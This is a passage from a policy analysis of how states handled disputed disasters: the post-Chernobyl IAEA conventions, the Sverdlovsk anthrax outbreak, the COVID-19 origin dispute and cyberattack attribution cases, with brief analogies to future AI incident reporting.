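The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including military ones, but does not mention weapons. In mid-August, the *Los Angeles Times*' *Chernobyl's Legacy* reported that negotiators had agreed to include military reactors, even those aboard warships, while the great powers opposed a duty to report radioactivity from weapons tests, which suggests the distinction was deliberate. States "may" notify others of accidents outside the treaty's conditions but do not have to.

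The duty to report also excludes near misses, so a warning shot in which nothing escaped would go unreported unless the state chose to disclose it. *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, an American law journal's note on the accident, recommended amending the convention to cover incidents as well as accidents.

Enforcement is weak. The state that had the accident makes the initial decision about whether it meets the conditions for notification, and the convention gives no one the right to inspect the site. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and most analyses traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear plant is. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state reported an accident.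 The levels were low, so perhaps no report was required, but other countries had no way to settle the matter.

The second treaty, the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a state in trouble ask others for experts, equipment or medical care. Those it asks must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms, but they may refuse. States also agree to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the state receiving help directs it within its own territory, and the helpers may ask for their costs back.

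Neither convention limited nuclear power. States could still build and run reactors of any design, including the RBMK, and the other reactors at Chernobyl returned to service. Cameron, in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (1988), calls the two treaties a considerable achievement, but adds that they show how determined states were to keep national control of nuclear matters. According to the IAEA, an international conference in 1991 still declared that safety should be enforced mainly by national authorities. Binding rules on power plant safety came only with a further convention in 1994.

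### Why the treaties came so quickly

One explanation is that the IAEA already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, and the agency had nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The obvious alternative, the nuclear agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was a Western body. A new institution acceptable to both blocs would probably have taken years to set up.

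But the IAEA had existed since 1957, and earlier attempts to produce such a treaty through it had failed. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes how states gave up on a draft agreement on emergency assistance in the 1960s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States, the Netherlands and Sweden asked the IAEA to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and mutual help. Governments thought negotiating one would take too long and settled for advisory guidelines.

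Another possible explanation is that the drafters of 1986 had those guidelines to work from. The IAEA had issued one set on emergency assistance in 1984 and another on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985. This helps explain how the drafters finished in five weeks, but not why governments suddenly wanted binding rules on subjects they had just decided to leave voluntary.

Some accounts credit glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. That explanation fits August, when foreign experts praised the Soviet presentation as frank, better than April, when his government tried to stay silent. Even in August the openness had limits, since the presentation omitted the rod flaw. Gorbachev also had more ordinary motives. Supporting a treaty let him appear as a sponsor of nuclear safety when much of Europe saw him as the man who had failed to warn it.

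The promises also required little of states. A state that joined the first convention owed its neighbours nothing under it unless it had a serious accident, and in return it gained a right to be warned by all the others. This is surely part of the reason nobody blocked the treaties. But the same promises would have required just as little in 1982, and governments did not make them then.

This time, people outside the Soviet Union had been exposed to fallout. West German farmers were ploughing in their vegetables because of an accident that Moscow had tried to hide. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States shared its regulator's reports with many other governments, and a presidential commission explained the accident within the year, so foreigners had a better account of its cause than they had of Chernobyl's in 1986. But the harm had not crossed a border, and the IAEA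 responded with voluntary measures: teams that reviewed a plant's safety when its government invited them, and a system for reporting incidents.

Of the five conditions set out earlier, harm across borders seems to have done more to bring about these treaties than clear evidence of cause, though two accidents are too few to settle the matter. The fallout created demand for treaties, and the IAEA and its guidelines let governments agree on them quickly. An agreement on how to build reactors would have demanded more of governments and probably taken longer.

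### The six questions applied to Chernobyl

Swedish scientists detected the accident within about two days, and Moscow admitted it only afterward. Moscow gave a detailed account four months later but left out defects that its own investigators had identified.

Everyone soon accepted that a Soviet reactor had exploded by accident, and nobody seriously blamed sabotage or a weapon. This was enough for governments to agree on a duty to warn. Experts had to revise the fuller explanation of the accident, which was needed to prevent another one.

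States never settled who was responsible. Soviet courts punished Dyatlov and other plant staff, but no foreign government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, which belonged to neither of the two existing treaties on liability for nuclear damage. Watanabe reports that by 1987 an IAEA committee regarded a global treaty on the liability of states as a longer-term possibility.

Governments also disagreed about what the accident meant for the future of nuclear power. Italians voted against it in referendums in 1987, while France went on building reactors. Governments did agree that an accident in one country can harm people in another, who need early warning. Limits on reactors would have required each government to conclude that its own reactors were dangerous too, and few did. Limits on AI development would require a similar admission, but the notification duties that some people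 propose for AI incidents would not.

The rivals knew they agreed that the accident showed the need for a warning system. Leaders on both sides had called for one in public, and both governments signed the resulting treaty. They had no such common knowledge about the accident's cause, because the Soviet government had reports on its reactor's defects that the other delegations in Vienna had never seen.

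## Sverdlovsk and COVID-19: outbreaks whose origin states disputed

Swedish scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout to a reactor without Soviet help. Foreigners investigating a disease outbreak usually have less evidence of its origin, because the same germ may exist in both wild animals and laboratory freezers, and the government under suspicion holds the records that would show where it came from. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed for over a decade about why people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax in 1979. More than six years after the first known cases of COVID-19, China and the United States still disagree about its origin.

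### A story about bad meat

Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, from infected meat or, rarely, by breathing in spores of the bacterium that causes it. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. The southern part of the city contained a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. According to a retrospective in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the military did not tell the civilian authorities what had happened, and hospital officials were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease.

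Reports of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. That March, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention were meeting in Geneva to review it, the American government asked Moscow for an explanation and made its suspicions public. The convention, signed in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows defensive work such as making vaccines. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other side or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials believed that spores had escaped from a plant making weapons the Soviet Union had promised to give up. Evidence of such a leak would also be evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, so its government had a strong reason to deny the leak.

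Moscow replied that people had eaten contaminated meat, and Soviet medical and veterinary journals published articles saying the same. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and presented this account in detail. They said that of 96 patients, 79 had caught anthrax by eating meat and 17 through the skin, and that all 64 deaths were among those who had eaten the meat.

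Four of the Americans who heard the Soviet case recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) that they thought it plausible but wanted more evidence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking Soviet officials for years to let independent scientists into the city.

The story was convincing because most of it was true. Livestock south of the city had died of anthrax that spring, and the disease had been in the region since before the revolution. Local officials had confiscated uninspected meat at checkpoints and burned it, and had put up posters warning people not to eat it. Even the death toll was about right. A foreign expert who checked each of these details would have found nearly all of them accurate, except the explanation of how the patients had caught the disease.

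### Mapping the victims against the wind

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia's president was Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details. But later that year, the head of the committee he had created to oversee biological and chemical disarmament doubted that the infection had come from the facility and promised a separate investigation. Its results had not appeared by late 1994.

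The new government let foreigners investigate. Meselson and colleagues worked in the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used a government list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate the families, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also read gravestones and interviewed the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. From these sources they gathered data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

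They knew the home and workplace of 66 of these patients, some of them survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of the 66 locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

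The date came from five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes for army reservists at a base inside it. Their classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, weather records from the local airport show the wind blowing along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings show a wind from that direction. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of that day's wind.

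An objection in the Russian press was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases nearby. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a plume disperses. As a cloud of spores drifts, it thins out but also widens and reaches more people. Between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind, the dose along the centre of the plume falls to a fortieth, while the total dose across its width falls only to a quarter. They could not say exactly how much escaped, because nobody knows how few spores can kill a person. Their estimates run from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

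The team got the weather data from an archive in Colorado and could probably have had it years earlier. But they also needed the victims' names and addresses, which only the accused state could provide. Getting those took thirteen years and a change of regime, and a plan for AI incidents can hardly count on having that much time or on a new government.

The study did not establish what had caused the release or what work the compound had been doing. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no escape. According to UTMB, a medical university in Texas, the release happened because a maintenance worker removed an air filter and nobody replaced it before production resumed. Miller reports in *Anthrax Mystery* that geneticists later sequenced bacteria from two of the victims and found an ordinary strain, similar to some used for vaccines. So the map alone could not show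 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. The violation became clear in 1992, when Russia admitted that the Soviet offensive programme had continued after the ban.

### Where COVID-19 may have come from

Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported the first known cases of COVID-19 in December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. There are two main explanations for how the virus, SARS-CoV-2, first infected a person. It may have passed from an animal, either directly from a bat or through another species. Or it may have infected someone during research, either in a laboratory or while scientists collected samples in the field.

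The evidence for an animal origin centres on the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. Many of the earliest known patients worked there or lived nearby, and genetic traces show that traders sold wild mammals that can catch viruses of this kind. The SARS outbreak of 2002 began with animals sold for food. Some geneticists think two early lineages of the virus spread to people separately, which is easier to explain if infected animals were on sale than if one researcher fell ill. Critics reply that doctors looked hardest for early cases around the market, and that people may have carried the virus there. No animal sampled at the market tested positive, but most of the traders' animals were gone by the time investigators took samples.

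The case for a laboratory accident starts with the fact that the outbreak was first detected in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and studied bat coronaviruses related to SARS. American intelligence agencies think some of the institute's staff took inadequate precautions. Wuhan scientists were also partners in a 2018 American grant proposal for work on bat coronaviruses, which the funder rejected. The proposal included plans to insert a "furin cleavage site", a feature that helps a virus enter human cells. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site, though its closest known relatives do not. But other coronaviruses have acquired these sites naturally, and a virus could have escaped from the laboratory without having been engineered. Nobody has shown that the institute had SARS-CoV-2, or a virus close enough to be its ancestor, before the outbreak.

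Each explanation therefore lacks one piece of evidence that might settle the matter. For an animal origin, it would be an infected animal or a trail leading back to the farm that supplied it. For a laboratory origin, according to an October 2023 memo by American intelligence officials, it would be information that a Chinese laboratory held the virus or a close relative. Hart quotes this memo in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, and adds that the officials had written "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on their list. They would find it hard to do much from outside China.

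### The inquiry China accepted

In April 2020 the Australian government called for an independent international inquiry into the origin of COVID-19. China's ambassador in Canberra suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May, China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put tariffs of about 80% on barley. Restrictions on wine, coal, lobster and other goods followed, and China lifted the last of them only in late 2024. Chinese officials said they were enforcing ordinary trade and food rules, and their investigation into barley prices had begun in 2018. Few people in Australia believed the timing was accidental, and other governments could see that calling for an inquiry might bring trade restrictions.

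China did support a resolution asking for a search for the virus's source. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, passed it on 19 May 2020, the same day the barley tariffs took effect. But the WHO had to negotiate the terms of the search with the Chinese government.

The result was a joint study by seventeen Chinese and seventeen international experts, who worked in Wuhan in early 2021 and published their findings in March. They rated a jump through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". They thought it "possible" that frozen food had brought the virus to Wuhan, an idea that Chinese officials favoured because the food could have come from abroad. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day of publication that the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis thoroughly enough. Fourteen governments, including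 those of the United States and Australia, complained that the experts had lacked access to complete original data. The leader of the international team later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report did not recommend studying it further.

China rejected the WHO's proposal for a second phase of the joint study, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A joint study gives the accused state a say in the conclusions, so that state is more likely to accept them, but its rivals are less likely to believe them.

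### Why American agencies disagree with one another

The United States has no single view on the origin either. In 2021 four of its intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their joint assessments, judged with low confidence that the virus had a natural origin. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) judged with moderate confidence that it came from a laboratory incident. Three other agencies could not decide. By June 2023 the Department of Energy had come to share the FBI's view, but with low confidence. In a report that month, which the conservative website Townhall reproduces in part, all the agencies agreed that the virus was not developed as a weapon, and nearly all agreed that it was not genetically engineered.

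These confidence levels rate the evidence behind a judgment. Low confidence means the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful credibility. Moderate confidence means it is credible but not well enough corroborated. An agency that calls a laboratory accident "more likely" with low confidence can therefore mean little more than that it leans toward that explanation.

In January 2025, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) moved from undecided to favouring a research-related origin, with low confidence. In the Associated Press report *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, Klepper (2025) notes that the change was not based on new intelligence. Politics only partly explains it. John Ratcliffe, President Trump's new CIA director, released the finding two days after he took office, and had already said in an interview that science and common sense pointed to a leak from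 the Wuhan institute. But according to The Washington Times (2025), President Biden's national security adviser had ordered the review, and the outgoing CIA director had pressed analysts for a firmer answer.

The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained a memo from that month by suing the government, and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. According to the memo, the CIA, FBI and Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin, while four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural one. All of them thought both explanations plausible. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but the censored memo does not reveal which ones or why.

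These analysts work for the same government and have access to much the same secret material, yet they have disagreed since 2021. This suggests that the evidence itself is ambiguous and that distrust of a rival is only part of the problem.

### What governments withheld, and what they published

In 2021 the WHO set up a new panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In its final report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (June 2025), the group concluded that most of the published scientific evidence supports an animal origin, but that it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. The group found no new support for the frozen-food hypothesis and no evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution.

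The group had asked China for information that it never received. The trade magazine MLO, in *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), quotes the WHO's list: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at its laboratories. The WHO had also asked for the health records of laboratory staff. The United States, too, had not granted the WHO's request for the data behind its intelligence reports. Both governments were asking others to accept their claims, whether intelligence judgments or denials, without the evidence.

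The panel's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban member signed but objected to evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all. The members may have had many reasons for these choices, but their governments' positions probably played a part.

Those positions had hardened in April 2025, when the White House replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page called *Lab Leak* (2025). The page lists five arguments, including that the virus has a biological characteristic "not found in nature" and that all cases stem from a single introduction into humans. Al Jazeera (2026) pointed out in an Arabic article that the page contains no new research and that other scientists have published evidence of at least two introductions. The suggestion of an unnatural feature is also hard to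 reconcile with the view of nearly all the American agencies that nobody engineered the virus.

Ten days later, in a white paper, China's State Council Information Office declared the search for the origin in China finished, again pointed to imported frozen food as a possible source, and called for investigations in other countries, particularly the United States. The WHO advisory group disagreed that the work in China was finished and found no new evidence for the frozen-food claim.

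Domestic politics made the American position harder for outsiders to read. In December 2024, Republicans on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory, while the Democrats published a separate report calling both a laboratory and a natural origin plausible. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in early 2023, about two thirds of Americans, including about 85% of Republicans and a little over half of Democrats, thought it definitely or probably true that the virus came from a laboratory in China. Only about three in ten respondents to a Pew survey in spring 2020 had thought it came from a laboratory. The questions differed, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable, but opinion seems to have changed much more than the evidence did.

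More documents were released in 2026, but they did not settle the dispute. On 16 June the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sent U.S. Right to Know its final response, enclosing the memo that described the agencies' split. Two days later ODNI issued a press release headlined *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. In it Tulsi Gabbard, the director, treated the leak as a fact and accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious-disease official, of helping to hide it. Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, notes that Fauci has repeatedly denied such charges and that the agencies have reached no definitive conclusion. Meanwhile, in Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the advisory group's original members restated their findings that the evidence favours an animal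 source and that certainty requires more data.

### A pandemic agreement without an agreed origin

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 did not prevent a treaty. On 20 May 2025, a few weeks after the rival publications, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the first of its kind and which will be legally binding on the states that join. China supported the agreement, and in the committee vote the day before its adoption, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained.

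Governments could agree on the treaty because most of its measures are useful whatever the origin of the last pandemic. Countries need to detect outbreaks early, share samples and distribute vaccines whether a virus comes from a farm or a laboratory. The treaty requires much less on issues where the origin would matter. It sets no firm limits on the wildlife trade or risky virus research, and it gives the WHO no power to make a government admit investigators or hand over laboratory records. If another pandemic began in a country that did not want an inquiry, investigators would face much the same difficulties as they did in Wuhan.

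The United States is not taking part in the treaty. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the WHO and an end to American participation in the negotiations. His reasons included the organization's handling of COVID-19 and its alleged failure to stay independent of member states' political influence. The dispute about Wuhan therefore helped to drive one of the two rivals out of the negotiations, although other countries still reached an agreement.

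The treaty isn't in force either. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect. Under the planned annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return would get a fair share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026. One of the main obstacles, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is that richer countries want companies to have anonymous access to the sequences, while poorer ones object that nobody could then tell which company owes them anything.

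Another obstacle is the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September 2026 governments were still discussing what the term should cover, including whether to leave out influenza viruses. Drafters of a trigger for AI incidents would have a similar problem, but would lack the several centuries of experience that governments have with epidemics. Governments now aim to put the annex before the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

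Soares treated the pandemic as a test of whether governments would restrict dangerous research, but the treaty mostly leaves out such restrictions. After an AI disaster, governments unsure whether misuse or loss of control was to blame might similarly agree to report incidents and help one another recover. Restrictions would be harder to agree on, because misuse suggests controlling who can use a model, while loss of control raises the question of whether anyone should be training such models at all.

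### The six questions for both outbreaks

| Question | Sverdlovsk | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone detect it? | Yes. Local doctors confirmed anthrax within days, but foreigners heard of it only months later. | Yes. Doctors in Wuhan noticed it in December 2019. |
| Did those who knew disclose it? | Moscow admitted the outbreak in 1980 and gave a false cause. | China reported the outbreak but has withheld much of the evidence on its origin. |
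| What caused it? | A leak of spores from Compound 19. Scientists established this in 1994. | Unknown. Published evidence favours an animal source. |
| Who was responsible? | The Soviet state. Russia later compensated the families. | Disputed. The White House blames a Chinese laboratory and American officials who funded it, and China rejects this. |
| What did it show about the future? | That the weapons convention could not catch a cheat. States did not agree on a remedy. | That another pandemic could come. States disagree about which precautions would prevent it. |
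| Did the rivals know that they agreed? | Not until 1992, and then only in part. | They know it about the danger of pandemics, but they do not agree on the origin. |

By 1994 there was little doubt about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and states spent much of the following decade negotiating an inspection system for the convention. But in 2001 the United States, which had made the original accusation, rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its own defence work and companies' secrets. Agreement on what had happened came too late to create much urgency, and it did not make inspections more attractive to the states that would have to admit inspectors.

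The two outbreaks differ in what the accused government probably knew. In 1979 somebody in the Soviet military almost certainly knew that the tainted-meat story was false, so a change of regime could bring the truth out. Chinese officials may have no such secret. In 2021 the American agencies judged that those officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak, and attributed their reluctance to cooperate partly to the officials' own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead. Fear of what investigators might find can make a government behave just as it would if it already knew. Chinese officials also cannot easily tell what the American government believes, because its intelligence office can release a memo describing divided agencies and, two days later, a statement that treats the matter as closed.

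## Cyberattacks: naming a culprit who denies it

After a cyberattack, the accuser often withholds evidence, whereas in Sverdlovsk and Wuhan the accused government held the records that outsiders most wanted to see. The victim's computers preserve traces of what the intruders did, and an intelligence agency may know who they were, but it rarely wants to explain how it knows. The accused government denies the charge and asks for proof. The United States and China have had this argument for more than a decade and would probably have it again after an AI incident that involved hacking.

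### From traces to an accusation

In cybersecurity, "attribution" usually means finding out who was responsible for an attack. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides this work into three layers. At the technical layer, investigators ask how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with other information to judge what kind of attacker could have done it. At the strategic layer, senior officials ask who was behind the attack and why.

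Many technical clues come from habit and carelessness. Hackers reuse code and servers because new ones take work, and some work regular hours. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. The officers had set their equipment to check for instructions during the working day in Shanghai and to stop at lunchtime, at night and on weekends. That year a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man whose photo album had a folder called "office". Details in the pictures led the researcher to a Chinese military building in Shanghai.

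An attacker can fake some of these clues, so analysts also consider what the attack required. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, needed detailed knowledge of one plant and centrifuges of the same type to test their code on. Few governments and probably no criminal gangs could have arranged that.

The answers become less certain towards the strategic layer. Investigators may learn from a log exactly which flaw the intruders used, but rarely why they came. Rid and Buchanan observe that a cyberattack that causes a short power cut could be a deliberate threat, a failed attempt at something worse, or an accident by intruders who were only looking around. Intelligence agencies can narrow the possibilities by using sources beyond the victim's computers. In the Moonlight Maze case, which came to light in 1998, hackers had entered systems at the Pentagon, NASA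 and several universities. American investigators used intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead pictures of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. Private companies publish the most detailed attribution reports, but they have no sources like these.

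The last step is political. Governments decide how many people to put on a case, when the evidence is good enough and whether to say anything, which is why Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it". Leaders may have to respond before the analysts have finished, and prejudice can take the place of missing evidence. In one hypothetical, Saudi investigators discover that Saudi Shia activists hacked the state oil company, and assume without proof that Iran gave the orders.

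According to Rid and Buchanan, a government-affiliated body in Beijing has translated their article into Chinese. Officials in both capitals can therefore learn the method from the same text. They still disagree about particular cases, partly because they don't see the same evidence.

### Sony: what secrecy protects and what it costs

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published employees' emails and unreleased films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un.

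On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. Its statement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, gives three technical grounds. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in some lines of code and in how it encrypted and deleted data. Internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware. The tools resembled those that hackers had used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources and methods.

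All three grounds connect the attack to earlier activity that the United States had blamed on North Korea. Anyone who doubted the earlier accusations had little reason to accept the new one. Some Americans also doubted it, including Sam Glines, who ran the security company Norse. He told CNN that North Korea was not responsible, and his company suspected former Sony employees.

North Korea denied hacking Sony, called the charge slander, and proposed a joint investigation. Its foreign ministry claimed to have "means to prove" its innocence, according to *N.Korea* (2014), a report by the German broadcaster DW. The White House refused the offer. DW's *US stands by accusations of North Korea cyber-attack involvement* (2014) reports that a spokesman replied that if North Korea wanted to help, it could admit its guilt and compensate Sony. Analysts quoted in AP's *N. Korea proposes joint probe over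 Sony hacking* (2014) considered the offer a ploy because, in their view, North Korea knew the United States would never accept.

The reason it could not accept became clearer a month later. CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015) relays a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had been inside North Korean networks for four years before the attack. According to the passage quoted in *Reactions to NYT Story on North Korean Cyber Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2015), the agency got in through the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world and through connections in Malaysia that North Korean hackers liked to use, with help from South Korea and other allies.

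Publishing that evidence in December would have shown North Korea which machines to clean and shown China that American spies were using its networks. A joint investigation would have required sharing the evidence with North Korea. It was also awkward to accuse another state of hacking when the evidence came from hacking. The White House therefore had good reason to refuse even a sincere offer, but its refusal let North Korea act as if it had nothing to hide.

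Rid and Buchanan think governments keep too much secret. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the Saudi state oil company and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's activities online, but gave no evidence linking the two. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers were more convincing because prosecutors listed victims, dates and stolen files. Even so, a private company had published more forensic detail about the same army unit fifteen months earlier. Publishing evidence lets outsiders check the analysis and protect their own networks, but it also alerts the hackers. When the Russian company Kaspersky described one Spanish-language spying operation in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour.

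In the Sony case, the United States eventually published detailed evidence. In 2018 prosecutors released a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer. It ran to 179 pages, according to IELR Blog's *U.S. Unseals Criminal Complaint Against N. Korean Programmer for Cyber Attacks*. AP reported that a North Korean official called Park a "non-entity" and the charges a smear campaign, and warned that they could harm talks between the two countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted* announced a later indictment that places Park and two others in North Korean military intelligence. Few Western specialists now doubt that North Korea did it. The details helped to persuade Western sceptics, but North Korea did not change its position.

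### NotPetya: six governments and perhaps one body of evidence

NotPetya was a destructive program that spread on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not recover the files. It disrupted Ukrainian banks, ministries and transport, and then companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

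Ukraine accused Russia of the NotPetya cyberattack within days, but its allies took almost eight months to publicly do the same. Britain, the United States, Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand blamed Russia within a week of one another in February 2018. The White House statement was a few sentences long and gave no evidence. Russia's government called the accusation groundless and part of a campaign against the country.

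A joint accusation is harder to dismiss as one government's grudge, and each government that joins risks its own reputation. But five of the six belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, so they may have relied on much of the same material. Six statements based on one secret source are much weaker evidence than two independent measurements, such as the readings Sweden and Finland each took with their own instruments after Chernobyl. Moscow could also point out that every accuser was an American ally. A statement from a neutral country with its own evidence would have been more convincing, but none made one that week.

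In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia still denied involvement. NotPetya had also damaged Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that its creators did not control where it spread. But the accusing governments held Russia responsible for releasing the program, whether or not Russia had meant to hit a Danish shipping line.

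### Olympic Destroyer: evidence planted for investigators

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, a program later named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the organizers' Wi-Fi, website and other systems. Staff restored most of them overnight. North Korea was an obvious suspect, and parts of the code resembled the work of the North Korean hackers whom the United States blamed for the Sony attack. Other parts resembled code that Chinese groups had used.

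Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record to each program, listing the tool versions used to build it. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a North Korean program, which seemed to be strong evidence of a common source. In March, Kaspersky's researchers showed that the record was forged. Olympic Destroyer contained code that the older tools listed there could not have produced, so somebody had copied the record from the North Korean program. This was a false flag, evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's.

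The forgery showed that someone wanted to frame North Korea, but researchers needed other evidence to find out who. An analyst at the American firm FireEye connected the booby-trapped documents that the hackers had emailed to their targets with servers from the 2016 attacks on American election systems. The *Washington Post* had reported in February that American intelligence officials blamed the GRU. The American and British governments publicly blamed it in October 2020. Russia, whose team the Olympic authorities had banned over doping, denied responsibility.

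The deception did not fool specialists for long, but for the first few days, when a crisis may be most dangerous, the best technical evidence pointed to the wrong country. False flags also help the guilty because, once everyone knows they exist, any accused government can say it was framed.

### Volt Typhoon: a counter-accusation and a reported admission

China made that argument about Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for hackers it exposed in May 2023. American agencies say the group works for the Chinese state and has entered the networks of power, water, transport and communications companies, including some in Guam, where the United States has large military bases. The hackers left little malware to analyse because they mostly used tools already on the victims' computers, and they sent their traffic through hijacked home and office routers.

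In February 2024 the American agencies and their allies warned that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They inferred this largely from the choice of targets, since a water company holds few secrets a spy would want. The inference is plausible, but it belongs to the strategic layer, where outsiders have the least evidence to check.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports in reply during 2024. The first argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to China to get more money from Congress. It relied heavily on internet addresses that Western security firms had listed, which is weak evidence because unrelated hackers often use the same machines. A later report cited Marble, a CIA tool for disguising the origin of code, which WikiLeaks exposed in 2017. Marble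 appears to be genuine, but the report did not show that anyone had used it in this case.

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the American delegation took them as an admission and a warning. China's embassy in Washington responded by accusing the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. The story depends on unnamed officials from one side and on their interpretation of the remarks. If they were right, Beijing had spent a year publishing reports that it knew to be false.

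### What the UN norms require

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave online, and the UN General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by them. Under these norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The experts also noted that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusations of wrongdoing "should be substantiated".

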